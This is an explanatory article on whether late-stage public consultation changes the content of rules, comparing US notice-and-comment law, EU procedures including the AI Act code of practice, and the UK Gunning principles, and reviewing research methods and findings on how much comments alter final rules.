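# Does late-stage public consultation change the content of AI safety rules?

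## What is late-stage consultation, and what does the law require of it?

Late-stage consultation is an invitation to comment on a rule, code or guideline after a full draft exists. It is one form of public consultation, in which a government body asks outsiders for their views on a measure before adopting it. Governments consult on bills, on regulations (binding rules that ministries and agencies write under powers a legislature has given them) and on non-binding texts such as guidelines. Officials may also consult earlier, by putting open questions to the public before they have written anything.

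The United States ordinarily makes federal regulations this way. Susan Dudley, a regulation scholar at George Washington University, said in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151* that many other developed countries focus on consulting particular stakeholders and do not usually ask the general public about complete drafts. The European Union and the United Kingdom have their own procedures, and all three jurisdictions have used some version of late-stage consultation for texts on AI safety.

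### The life of a rule

An American federal regulation starts when an agency puts a problem on its agenda, perhaps because Congress has passed a statute ordering it to act, or because of an accident or a change of president. Officials then talk to companies, researchers and campaign groups, and sometimes publish a request for information, which is a call for views that comes before, or without, any proposed rule. Staff draft the text and an analysis of its costs and benefits. The agency's lawyers and leadership review the draft, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the White House budget office, also reviews the more significant rules. The agency publishes its draft, the proposed rule, in the government's daily journal, the *Federal Register*, only after this review. The public usually has 30 to 60 days to comment. Staff read the comments, revise the text if they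 choose, send it through review again and publish the binding version, the final rule. They publish it with a preamble, a non-binding explanation in which the agency answers comments.

The general public therefore enters at the second-to-last stage, after the agency has chosen its approach and defended it to the White House. The following sections use "pre-draft access" for earlier contact with the drafters through meetings, calls, workshops or advisory groups. In 1992 the administrative lawyer E. Donald Elliott compared public comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that in real life happens elsewhere. Whether or not he was right, the law of late-stage consultation matters because it settles what officials owe to people who first take part at this stage.

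### United States: notice, comment and answer

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the procedure for most regulations, known as notice-and-comment. The agency must publish a notice that cites its legal authority and describes either the proposed rule or the topics it would cover. It must then let interested persons submit written data, views or arguments. After considering the relevant material in these submissions, it must include in the final rule a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. A rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.

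Read literally, the Act would allow an agency to consult on a list of issues without a draft. Agencies publish full drafts anyway, probably in large part because of case law. A student note in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake*, contrasts the Act's few lines on consultation with the much more demanding procedure that judges built on them in the 1970s and 1980s.

The duty to answer comments is one of those judicial additions. The Act requires agencies to consider comments but does not require them to reply. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces the duty to courts in the 1970s, which reasoned that an agency that left vital questions unanswered had not reached its decision rationally, and treated silence as a defect in the rule itself. In 2015 the Supreme Court went further in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, describing a procedural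 duty under the Act to consider and respond to significant comments. The Court made the remark in passing, in a case about something else, but lower courts have relied on it ever since.

An agency's duty to reply therefore depends on whether a comment is "significant". Courts commonly ask whether the comment is relevant and whether accepting it would require a change to the rule. Agencies need not reply to comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. The line is hard to draw, and Levin gives an example in which two appeals courts disagreed about the same comment. A New York land conservancy had warned the Treasury that a tax regulation might discourage people from donating land for conservation. The Eleventh Circuit held that the Treasury had answered too briefly, while the Sixth Circuit held that the comment was too general to need an answer.

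A comment can stop a rule without changing its text if the agency doesn't answer it properly. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan for cutting air pollution that drifts across state lines. The Environmental Protection Agency had designed the plan for 23 states, but litigation had removed about half of them. The majority thought the agency had not properly answered the objection that a smaller plan might no longer be cost-effective. The four dissenting justices replied that only one comment in a voluminous record had raised the point, and ambiguously at best. Critics of the duty to respond to comments also worry that it slows rulemaking and that well-funded groups can flood an agency with material it must then work through.

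An agency does not have to agree with the comments it answers. It can respond to a strong objection with a few paragraphs of reasons and leave the text unchanged. It also does not owe the reply to the person who commented, and preambles often answer many comments together without identifying who raised an issue. According to Levin, the agency owes the duty to the public at large. So someone harmed by a rule can sue over an unanswered comment that another person submitted, but a commenter who has suffered no concrete harm beyond the missing reply probably cannot sue.

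When a case reaches court, the judge asks whether the rule is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under the Supreme Court's 1983 *State Farm* decision, the agency must have examined the relevant data and given a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. The judge may not replace the agency's policy with one the judge prefers. Because the court is testing the agency's reasoning, a rule could pass even if it followed none of the commenters' wishes.

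### Why deleting is safer than rewriting

A second judicial doctrine limits how much an agency can change a proposed rule in response to comments. Courts require the final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, a phrase that dates from a 1974 case. This requirement lets agencies act on what they learn from consultation without making the notice worthless. According to the Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Memorandum* (2024), a guide to the case law, the usual test is whether interested parties should have anticipated that the change was possible, and so should have commented on the subject during the comment period. The notice was inadequate if a new round of comments would give them their first chance to raise criticisms that might persuade the agency.

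A dispute about pistols shows how the logical outgrowth test works. A stabilising brace straps a heavy pistol to the shooter's forearm. Some owners rested it against the shoulder, which made the weapon resemble a short-barrelled rifle, a category that federal law controls tightly. In 2021 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives proposed a points system for deciding which braced pistols counted as rifles, and received hundreds of thousands of hostile comments. Its final rule in 2023 replaced the points system, which commenters had attacked, with a six-factor balancing test. In *Mock v. Garland* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a challenge to the rule would probably succeed. The court thought it "relatively straightforward", in words that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas later quoted,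 that the balancing test was not a logical outgrowth of the points system.

If the agency had scrapped the points system without replacing it, a complaint of unfair surprise would have had little chance, because everyone who reads a proposal knows that the agency may not adopt it. The Department of Transportation memorandum cites a 1994 case in which the federal railway regulator proposed to regulate every aspect of safety for railway bridge workers but in the end left some aspects to another agency's existing rules. The appeals court in Washington said it took "no great leap of logic" to foresee that a proposal might lead to no rule, or to only part of one.

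If a company asks an agency to strike out an obligation (a single instruction saying what someone must, must not or may do), the agency can do so in the final rule. If a campaign group asks for an obligation the proposal never hinted at, the agency may need to issue a second proposal and hold a second comment period. This gives agencies a legal incentive to favour requests for deletion, but it does not by itself prove that rules grow weaker after comment.

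The incentive also has limits. Deleting text is safe when it leaves people as free as they were before, but removing an item from a list of permitted things tightens a rule. In a 1985 case, the Department of Agriculture had proposed a list of approved foods for a nutrition programme for mothers and young children. The list included flavoured milk, and the department's discussion of sugary foods did not mention it. After receiving comments, the department removed flavoured milk from the list. The Fourth Circuit held that chocolate manufacturers, who had seen no reason to defend its inclusion, had received no fair warning.

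Agencies can also leave themselves room to adopt a stricter final rule by raising the relevant questions in the notice of the proposal. The workplace safety regulator once proposed a limit of 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, then adopted a limit of 50. In 1980 the appeals court in Washington upheld the change because the agency had asked in its notice whether 100 left an adequate margin of safety and whether it should consider early, subclinical effects of lead. A dissenting judge called the reasoning "wholly illogical", and even the majority thought the agency would have done better to list alternative limits and invite comments on each.

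An agency must give reasons even when it drops provisions it had proposed. In 2016 the federal bureau that oversees offshore oil and gas proposed to overhaul its air-pollution rules, and it received 81 comments. Its final rule of 2020 kept the basic structure of the old regulations and adopted only a limited number of the proposed changes. Environmental groups sued, and in March 2026 a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the rule in *Healthy Gulf v. Bureau of Ocean Energy Management*. He reasoned that a proposal is not a policy, so an agency that retreats from one needs no special justification beyond the satisfactory explanation that every rule needs. The bureau had pointed to doubts about its legal powers and to industry comments on cost, one of which estimated the ten-year cost at more than $3.4 billion, over ten times the bureau's own estimate. The bureau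 might have retreated without those comments, because a new president had taken office between the proposal and the final rule and had ordered agencies to reconsider burdens on energy production.

### Rules that skip the proposal

The Act does not require notice and comment for rules on military or foreign affairs, agency management, public property, loans, grants, benefits or contracts. It also exempts interpretive rules, general policy statements and rules of internal procedure. An agency may also skip the proposal when it finds "good cause", meaning that consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It then often issues an interim final rule, which is binding immediately, and takes comments afterwards. A direct final rule, meant for uncontroversial matters, takes effect on a set date unless somebody objects.

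About one in nine major federal rules issued in the twelve years to 20 January 2025 were interim final or direct final rules with no earlier proposal, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Agencies issued 1,177 major rules in that time, roughly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, and 128 fell into this group. Of the 128, 116 were interim final rules, and agencies cited good cause for 82 of those. Fifty-five of the 128 were responses to COVID-19.

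Agencies invited comments on 115 of the 116 interim final rules and received them on 109, but they followed only 52 with a later final rule. In 49 of those 52, they documented that they had considered the comments. The other 64 had no later text that a comment could have changed. Levin argues that the duty to respond to comments supplies much of the discipline that an interim rule would otherwise lack. In principle it does, but an agency meets that duty in a final rule, and more than half of these interim rules had not been followed by one. Levin also quotes two critics of interim rules, Kristin Hickman and Mark Thomson, who say that agencies become more committed to a text, and less likely to change it, as the process goes on. They are criticizing rules already in force, but an agency that has just published a polished proposal surely has a milder form of the same reluctance.

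GAO's data end on the day the present administration took office. In an April 2025 White House memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, the president told agency heads to repeal "facially unlawful" regulations without notice and comment wherever the good-cause exception allows. The memorandum ties unlawfulness to ten Supreme Court decisions and treats keeping such a rule in force as plainly contrary to the public interest. By late September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025), agencies had used various exceptions in scattered cases, the Department of Energy far more than the others. The department issued four direct final rules weakening anti-discrimination requirements and received more than 70,000 responses. It withdrew one of the rules and postponed the other three. Objections sent after publication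 can evidently still stop or delay a rule, at least when there are enough of them or a lawsuit looks likely. Whether courts will accept the broader use of good cause is unsettled.

### European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation, and the Parliament and the Council of member-state governments amend and adopt it. The Commission also writes delegated and implementing acts, which are detailed rules made under existing laws. It consults the public both early and late in the process. Before drafting a significant measure, it usually publishes a call for evidence, a short paper on the problem and the options, and accepts responses for about four weeks. For bigger initiatives it adds a questionnaire, normally open for twelve weeks. Once it has adopted a legislative proposal, it takes feedback for eight weeks and passes a summary to the Parliament and the Council.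 It generally posts draft delegated and implementing acts online for four weeks of feedback before adoption, which is the closest EU equivalent to notice-and-comment.

Consultation has a much weaker legal basis in the EU than in the United States. The Treaty on European Union requires the Commission to consult broadly with the parties concerned, but the time limits come from the Commission's own guidelines. When the Commission first set minimum standards for consultation in 2002, it said they were not legally binding, partly because it did not want opponents to challenge its proposals in court for lack of consultation.

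Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and the Court of Justice can annul an act that lacks them. For measures of general application, though, the court accepts a statement of the overall situation and the objectives, without an answer to each argument raised. In *Atlanta* (1999), a case about banana imports, the court also refused to extend the right to a hearing, which protects individuals in administrative cases, to the making of legislation. However, if a treaty or regulation requires institutions to consult a particular body, the court can annul a measure adopted without that consultation. Private parties can rarely bring a direct action against a general measure. The European Ombudsman can investigate consultation failures and publish criticism, but cannot annul measures.

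Codes of practice are even harder to challenge in court. A code of practice is a detailed voluntary text that companies can follow to show that they meet a legal duty. Article 56 of the EU's AI Act requires the AI Office, part of the Commission, to "encourage and facilitate" such codes for general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models able to do many different tasks. The office may invite the companies that provide those models, and national authorities, to take part in the drafting. Civil society organisations, academics, other businesses and independent experts "may support the process". The article does not require a public comment period, a minimum time or a reply to contributions, so a participant who felt ignored would have almost no grounds to sue. The drafters of the first code, which the Commission published in July 2025, chose to circulate successive drafts for feedback.

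### United Kingdom

British law, by contrast, imposes no general duty to consult. The duty arises when a statute requires consultation, when a public body has promised it, or when past practice gives people a legitimate expectation of it. But a body that does consult, even voluntarily, must do so properly, and the courts have established what that involves.

The standard comes from *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a dispute over school closures in London. The judge adopted four requirements that counsel had put forward, now known as the Gunning principles:

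1. Consultation must take place while proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. The body must give enough reasons for its proposals to allow intelligent consideration and response.
3. It must allow adequate time.
4. It must conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes its decision.

Courts have not read the first principle as a ban on late-stage consultation, although its wording looks like one. A body may consult on a preferred option or a complete draft, so long as it is genuinely open to change. The principle rules out consulting after the decision has in substance been made, which claimants find hard to prove unless minutes or emails reveal it.

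In *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled on a consultation about a full draft. Central government had cut the funding for help with council tax, a local property tax, and a statute required each council to publish a draft replacement scheme and consult on it. Haringey's draft passed the shortfall on to claimants, and its consultation papers gave the impression that there was no alternative. The court held the consultation unlawful because fairness required at least a brief mention of the alternatives, such as raising the tax or drawing on reserves, and of why the council had rejected them. By then the scheme had been running for well over a year, and the court declared the consultation unlawful without ordering the council to start again.

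Consulting early has its own risks. In 2007 the High Court ruled against the government over its consultation on nuclear power. Ministers had promised "the fullest public consultation" before supporting new reactors, but the paper they issued looked like a preliminary list of issues, with no proposal and too little information for a sensible response. The principles may not apply at all when officials are only gathering information. The Court of Appeal took that view in 2023 of a government survey of disabled people, because the survey put no specific proposal to them. A call for evidence on AI could well be treated the same way.

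British law has no equivalent of the American duty to answer significant comments. The fourth Gunning principle requires decision-makers to consider consultation responses, but not to publish a reply to them. Cabinet Office guidance asks departments to publish a response within twelve weeks of a consultation closing, or explain the delay, but the guidance has no legal force. Judges must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that a lawful consultation would not have led to a substantially different outcome. They will not strike down an Act of Parliament because of flaws in the consultation that preceded it.

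| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After publication of a proposed rule, usually for 30 to 60 days; exceptions allow agencies to skip this step | Call for evidence before drafting; usually four weeks on draft delegated and implementing acts; no set stage for AI codes of practice | While proposals are still formative; a full draft is acceptable if minds remain open |
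| Duty to respond | Agency must answer significant comments, normally in the preamble | Binding acts must state reasons; no general duty to answer contributions | Body must conscientiously consider responses; publishing a reply is mostly a matter of guidance |
| Court enforcement | Strong: courts can set aside a rule over an unanswered comment or a final text nobody could have foreseen | Weak: courts review the statement of reasons, not the Commission's own consultation standards | Moderate: courts apply the Gunning principles, but often refuse a remedy if the result would have been the same |

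## How can anyone tell whether comments changed a rule?

Courts check whether an agency dealt properly with comments, and they can usually do so without knowing whether the comments changed anything. Researchers who want to know whether they did have a harder job, because the public record normally contains the draft, the comments, the final text and the agency's explanation, but not the text the agency would have published had it received no comments.

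*Change* is any difference between the draft and the final text, whatever caused it. *Alignment* is agreement between a participant's request and the final text, whether or not the participant caused it. *Influence* is a difference in the final text that would not exist without a participant's input. Change and alignment together do not establish influence. For example, the 2020 offshore air-pollution rule moved in the direction of industry's complaints, but the change of president could explain that even if the complaints had no effect.

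Influence is also hard to assign to one participant. If ten companies ask for the same deletion and any one of them would have persuaded the agency, then no single company made a difference, although the ten together did. It therefore often makes more sense to study the influence of a coalition than of a single letter.

### What researchers measure

One approach is to read what commenters asked for and check by hand what they got. *Policy Influence*, a dissertation chapter, does this to study mass comment campaigns, in which a group organises many identical or nearly identical comments. Its sample covers 76 proposed rules from 36 agencies. Coders scored each commenter from +2, if the agency had met most of the commenter's requests, to −2, if the rule had moved decidedly the other way. They also sorted commenters into coalitions, so that a campaign group's form letters counted as part of the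 same effort as its lawyers' long technical comment.

The coders took the issues from the comments themselves, including requests to leave part of the draft alone, so a commenter can score well even where the text stays the same. The method misses issues that no commenter raised. A group that asks for twice what it expects will also appear to have lost, even if it gets exactly what it hoped for. The score measures alignment, and the chapter does not present it as proof of cause. An alternative is to fix the list of issues in advance. According to the same chapter, Steven Balla and colleagues did this for 22 Environmental Protection Agency rules, checking five features such as the number of regulated entities and the compliance deadline. This makes rules easier to compare, but all five features carried equal weight, and commenters may have cared most about something that wasn't on the list.

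Hand-coding is slow, so Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, used a computer to search final rules for wording from 264,709 comments. The rules came under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened American financial regulation after the financial crisis. For each comment, they counted the words in every phrase of ten or more words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Phrases that long rarely match by chance. One of the highest-scoring comments came from a campaign group, Occupy the SEC. It had asked for a restriction on banks' investments to cover their top employees' investments too, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, made that change.

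Shared wording can still overstate or understate a comment's influence. Carpenter and colleagues count words in the preamble as well as in the binding text, so an agency that repeats an objection at length to reject it raises the objector's score. The agency and the commenter may also have copied the same phrase from a third source, such as a statute. But an agency that adopts an idea in its own words adds nothing to the count, and a deletion leaves no words to match. The researchers did find one high-scoring comment, from the credit-rating firm Standard & Poor's, that had successfully asked for a deletion. It presumably scored high because the SEC discussed the comment when it explained the deletion.

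Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comments that Count* that shared wording shows what a regulator discussed but not which side it took. They studied 25 SEC rules on corporate governance and more than 6,600 comment letters. For each material change between the proposed and final rule, they recorded whether the letters the SEC cited in discussing the change had argued for or against it. Their measure therefore shows whether the SEC moved toward or away from what each cited letter wanted. However, the citations are part of the SEC's own account of its reasons, which it writes knowing that a court may read it. An official who had already decided on a change would still want to cite the letters that supported it.

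In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey compares proposed rules with final rules without using the comments. His software breaks each instruction into an actor, a verb such as "must" or "may", an action and an object, then looks for each proposed obligation in the final rule. Some obligations survive, some reappear in modified form, and some have no recognisable match. The final rule may also contain obligations with no match in the proposal.

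The comparison tracks wording, and Leahey warns that an obligation can lose its wording and keep its substance. Substance can also change with little change in wording. Changing one number made the workplace limit for lead in air twice as strict, and a program of this kind would probably treat that as a light edit. The method also doesn't examine comments, so it can measure change but not alignment or influence.

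Another approach compares what commenters asked for with the rule at more than one stage. In *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Chuck Downing, Gabriel Pündrich and Gabriel Voelcker describe using a large language model to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 SEC proposals. The model matched the answers in each letter to the specific questions the SEC had asked the public in its proposals, which produced about 395,000 separate positions. The researchers then checked whether each position agreed with the draft, and whether it agreed with the SEC's eventual decision to adopt or drop the provision.

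Looking at two stages helps to distinguish people who got more of what they wanted after the draft from people who liked the draft to begin with. But people who agree with the draft may have helped to shape it or may just share the agency's views. The method also covers only the questions the agency chose to ask, and sorting provisions into "adopted" or "dropped" misses those the agency kept but weakened. The three researchers say that they measured alignment, and that meetings and other contacts before the proposal also matter.

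Researchers can also ask the officials. When the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, proposed its "Do Not Call" rule against unwanted telemarketing, it received thousands of supportive comments. *Policy Influence* reports that, according to officials, this response "scared off" members of Congress whom the industry was counting on to block the rule. If they were right, the comments protected the draft, an effect that comparing the draft with the final rule would not reveal.

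But officials are not neutral witnesses. In the United States, they have a legal reason to say that they considered every significant comment and to deny that sheer numbers swayed them. In response to several pressure campaigns, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that it had to base its decisions on the facts and the law in the record. Interviewees may also believe the official version, or may not remember which of several pressures came first.

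### When the draft already contains the concession

All the textual measures take the published draft as their starting point, but a draft may not simply record what the regulator wanted. The political scientist Brian Libgober examined this problem in *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020). The comments are "endogenous" because people decide whether to write after seeing the proposal. A regulator who knows this can choose the proposal with their likely response in mind.

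*Formalizing the Theory*, an appendix to the dissertation that contains *Policy Influence*, sets out the model from Libgober's 2018 working paper. The regulator has a preferred policy of its own but also cares, to varying degrees, about what each potential commenter wants. Everyone's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance between the final policy and their ideal. In slightly rearranged notation, the regulator chooses the policy *x* that minimises

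a₀(x − g)² + a₁(x − p₁)² + a₂(x − p₂)² + …

where *g* is the regulator's own ideal, *p₁*, *p₂* and so on are the commenters' ideals, and the *a* terms are the weights that the regulator gives to each. The solution is a weighted average:

x = (a₀g + a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + …) / (a₀ + a₁ + a₂ + …)

In this model, the regulator may not know exactly what each group wants and has to guess. By commenting, a group shows the regulator what it actually wants. A company therefore comments only if it expects correcting the guess to be worth more than the cost of writing. If the regulator has guessed correctly, the company stays silent, even though its wishes have already moved the rule in its favour.

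A numerical example shows how badly this can mislead a researcher who compares drafts with final rules. In it, higher numbers mean stricter rules.

In case A the regulator wants 10 and the industry wants 2. The regulator gives the industry's wishes as much weight as its own, because it fears a lawsuit or an angry Congress, so it proposes the average, 6. The industry has no new information to give the regulator, and the final rule stays at 6. The industry has moved the rule by 4, even though the text did not change after the proposal was published.

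In case B the regulator also wants 10, but does not intend to compromise. It proposes 14, waits for the industry to complain, and lowers the rule to 10. The text has changed by 4 in the direction commenters asked for, but the comments had no effect because the regulator would have finished at 10 anyway.

| | Regulator wants | Draft | Final rule | Change after comments | What industry really moved |
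|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 10 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Case B | 10 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Treating a change to a rule as evidence of commenters' influence gives the opposite of the right answer in both cases. Checking whether commenters got what they wanted doesn't fix this, because in case B they got much of it.

Both cases are plausible. Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* cites a 2007 paper in which Shapiro, a scholar of rulemaking, suggested that agencies may "over-propose" so that they can look responsive when people object. The logical outgrowth doctrine gives them another reason to start high, because trimming a proposal is legally safer than adding to it. In case A, the regulator has already avoided the fight, so it should receive few threats. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023) classed 80% of 300 comments on 30 financial rules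 as purely informational, with no threat to go to court or appeal to Congress. That may mean that regulators respond mainly to information, but the result would be roughly the same if they had made concessions to their most dangerous opponents in advance.

Du and colleagues tried to rule out case B, which they call "regulatory theater". They reasoned that if the SEC always meant to trim its proposals, and investors knew this, share prices should not react when the final rule appeared. But among companies that had asked for rules friendlier to management, those whose letters the SEC cited in making such changes lost 0.7% over three days, while the others gained about as much. This is useful evidence against trimming that investors expected, but weaker evidence against a plan the SEC kept secret, because investors who didn't know of the plan would also have been surprised by the trimming.

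Regulators can also use comments in ways that fall between these two cases. Potter (2013), in *Responsive or Preemptive Bureaucracy?*, models an agency that sets its proposal with Congress and the president in mind, then uses feedback from interest groups to win concessions from them. Suppose the agency wants a rule with a strictness of 10 but proposes 6 because it believes the White House will accept no more. Strong comments in favour of a tougher rule then help it persuade the White House to accept 10. The comments caused the change, although they didn't change anyone's mind at the agency. *Feasibility and Feedback*, presented at a 2026 conference, models the agency's choice of comment period length together with the position of its proposal.

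### One rule, three scores

Even where the regulator drafts honestly, the measures can give different results for the same rule. In a hypothetical example, a proposed rule for cold-storage warehouses, which use ammonia as a refrigerant, contains ten obligations. A trade association submits a comment asking for a higher limit on the amount of ammonia in a building, no quarterly reports and no yearly inspection by an outside engineer. The comment makes its case in the association's own words and suggests no replacement text.

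| Obligation | What the agency does in the final rule | Obligation matching | Hand-coded requests | Shared wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4: training and signs | Keeps them as they are | 4 survive | None made | 0 words |
| 5 to 7: alarms and valves | Rewrites them in plainer English, with the same duties | 3 removed, 3 new | None made | 0 words |
| 8: ammonia limit | Raises it from 5 tonnes to 10 | 1 modified | Met | 0 words |
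| 9: quarterly reports | Deletes them | 1 removed | Met | 0 words |
| 10: yearly inspection | Keeps it, and quotes the association's objection in the preamble to explain why | 1 survives | Refused | 40 words |
| **Total** | | **5 survive, 1 modified, 4 removed, 3 new** | **2 of 3 met** | **40 words** |

Two of the ten proposed obligations changed in substance, but obligation matching suggests that the comment period transformed the rule, because only five came through untouched. In hand-coding, the association could fairly score +2 because it got most of what it asked for. A residents' group that had asked the agency to leave the draft alone would score badly on the same rule. The wording measure also gives the association a positive score, but all forty words come from the one argument the association lost.

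None of the three scores measures the association's influence. Suppose the agency raised the ammonia limit because the association's test results convinced its engineers, but dropped the quarterly reports because another regulator had begun to collect the same figures. Then the association changed one obligation out of ten. To find that out, a researcher would need the agency's internal papers or candid interviews with its engineers.

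### Who bothers to comment

The people who comment are not a random sample of the people a rule affects. Libgober's model implies that people who are content with a draft have little reason to comment, so the record would probably be full of complaints. A final rule might therefore disappoint nearly all its commenters and still suit most of the people it governs.

The expectation holds only in part. *Public Pressure*, another chapter of the dissertation, finds no general bias towards negative comments. Most commenters supported the Obama administration's draft rules, largely because campaign groups with sympathetic members had asked them to write. Companies, by contrast, overwhelmingly opposed Obama-era proposals in the hand-coded sample for *Policy Influence*, and were friendlier to those of the first Trump administration. So a simple tally of comments for and against a rule will partly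 reflect who is in power and who has organised.

Organisations also choose when to campaign. According to the dissertation's *Conclusion*, business groups are likely to mobilise public pressure only when it will probably help their cause, so their campaigns will coincide with victories even if the campaigns add nothing. Campaign groups more often have other reasons to mobilise, such as recruiting members, so they will lose more often because they also campaign when they are unlikely to win.

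*Formalizing the Theory* explains a problem with the simple version of Libgober's model. If companies know how much weight the regulator gives them, and comment only when they gain from it, then every comment should produce a change, but many rules attract comments and stay the same. The appendix suggests two changes to the model. Commenters may be unsure how much the regulator cares about them, or whether pressure could make it care more. They may also gain something from commenting that doesn't depend on the result, such as preserving the right to sue or showing members that they tried to change the rule. A researcher who counts comments made for these other benefits as failed attempts at persuasion will underestimate how well comments work when commenters expect them to succeed.

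Agencies also affect which rules receive comments, because they can often avoid notice-and-comment altogether. *Strategic avoidance and rulemaking procedures* presents a model in which more biased agencies avoid the process less, because courts distrust them and they need supportive comments to defend their rules. If that is right, the rules that researchers can study come disproportionately from agencies with strong views of their own, and findings about how comments affect those rules may not apply to others.

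### What a convincing test would need

None of these methods can establish what the rule would have been without the comments. A dated internal record of what the agency planned to adopt when it published the draft would help a good deal. In case B, the record would show that the agency already planned to adopt 10 when it proposed 14, so the proposal was only for show. The record would not be enough in case A, where the regulator gave way before publication. A researcher would need earlier drafts, ideally from before the staff began to worry about the industry, and a log of who had spoken to the staff.

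A test would also need to compare provisions that attracted comments with similar provisions that did not, where the reasons for the difference were unrelated to the agency's plans. Officials in the United States could not lawfully discard comments at random, but someone else could randomly choose who gets help writing them. Suppose small organisations listed the changes they wanted in 200 proposed rules, and a charity then paid for expert comments on a randomly chosen 100 of them. If agencies made the requested changes more often in those 100, the comments would be the most likely explanation, because of the random choice. The study would have to include proposals that agencies later abandoned. Du and colleagues and the coders for *Policy Influence* examined only proposals that led to a final rule, so they could not see any that agencies abandoned because of comments.

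Such an experiment would measure the effect of extra comments on drafts as they stand, but not what happened before publication, where the evidence is thinner because meetings leave few written traces. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, studied both stages without comparing texts. He tracked companies' share prices in the minutes and hours after the Federal Reserve announced a proposed or final rule under the Dodd-Frank Act. He compared companies that had met officials or sent comments with their most similar competitors that had not. If investors bid up the first group more, they evidently thought the rule favoured it.

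Matching competitors rules out some alternative explanations, such as a rule that is good for all large banks. It cannot rule out all of them, because companies that ask for a meeting may differ from their rivals in unrecorded ways, including how much they stand to gain from a rule the Fed was going to write anyway. Libgober calls it "more speculative, although plausible" that the lobbying produced the gains. The method also works only for publicly traded companies, so it cannot measure what consumer groups or trade unions gain from lobbying.

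## How much do rules change after the comment period?

Most proposed American rules change before they become final. Recent counts suggest that agencies keep only a third to a half of proposed obligations in their original wording. Researchers have argued for three decades about how much of that change comes from comments, partly because some count whole rules, some count the issues that commenters raise, and the newest studies count single obligations.

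### The sceptics and an early reply

E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), compared public comment to Kabuki theatre in 1992. His remark carries weight because it draws on his own experience, but it is not a measurement of how much rules change.

In 1998, Marissa Golden compared 11 proposed rules from three agencies with their final versions. The agencies had changed most of them after comments, but only one change affected the core of the policy, according to Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) in *Deliberative Rulemaking*. Golden also noticed that agencies tended to change rules when commenters agreed about what was wrong.

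In 2004 William West, later a co-author of that review, reported on 42 rules drawn at random from the *Federal Register*. He interviewed officials who had worked closely on them, which gave him evidence about motives that the texts lacked. Sixteen rules had changed significantly and none fundamentally, and West doubted that comments had caused even the significant changes. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, it has often spent years on analysis and on winning agreement inside government. A basic change would waste much of that work and might require a second comment period. West concluded that comments were mainly a way for Congress and the White House to learn how their constituents felt.

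Susan Webb Yackee's 2006 study of 40 rules from four agencies, about as many rules as West studied, was more hopeful. She concluded that interest groups' comments "can and often do affect" the content of final rules. She had chosen rules that attracted little public attention, and she warned that her result might not hold for prominent ones. A well-informed letter may have more influence on an obscure rule because there are fewer competing pressures.

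Golden and Yackee agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both saw agencies alter drafts after comments. They differ over how much the alterations mattered, and a count of changed rules cannot settle that because it treats a rule with one corrected date the same as a rule with fifty rewritten duties. Small differences in definition also change the totals considerably. Stuart Shapiro's Mercatus Center paper on high-profile rules cites his earlier count of more than 900 rules from the Clinton and George W. Bush years. The main text gives the share that changed in response to comments as nearly half, while a footnote gives it as about 30% of the rules that received any comments.

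### Counting issues instead of rules

Shapiro counted issues in that paper, since agencies usually sort their replies by subject. He and two assistants went through the preambles to 12 rules that seven agencies issued between late 2008 and late 2011, on subjects from cigarette warnings to construction cranes. Each rule was expected to have an economic effect of at least $100 million in a year, and the rules received an average of 1,126 comments each. The preambles contained 708 issues, and 660 of them were criticisms.

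Agencies agreed with commenters on 42% of the issues. On about one in eleven of those they still changed nothing, either because they thought the draft already dealt with the point or because the statute forbade the change. So commenters obtained a change on about 38% of the issues. This is a much more encouraging figure than West's, but the kind of request made a large difference:

| What the commenter raised | Share of issues on which the agency agreed |
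|---|---|
| A request to clarify the text | 54% |
| A request for a looser rule | 41% |
| A request for a stricter rule | 35% |
| An economic argument | 29% |
| An argument that the agency lacked legal authority | 14% |

The rows overlap because an economic argument can support a request for either a looser or a stricter rule. The gap between looser and stricter requests was too small to rule out chance, which is mildly surprising because agencies can delete obligations more safely than they can add them.

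Legal objections succeeded least often, in 6 of 42 cases, although Shapiro had expected agencies to give way to commenters who might sue. A good explanation, which he suggests, is that these commenters usually argue that the whole rule, or a large part of it, is unlawful. An agency that agreed would withdraw the proposal, so the case would never appear in a study of final rules. When agencies rejected a legal objection, their replies averaged 552 words, compared with 207 for other objections. A long reply in a preamble is therefore poor evidence that a comment succeeded.

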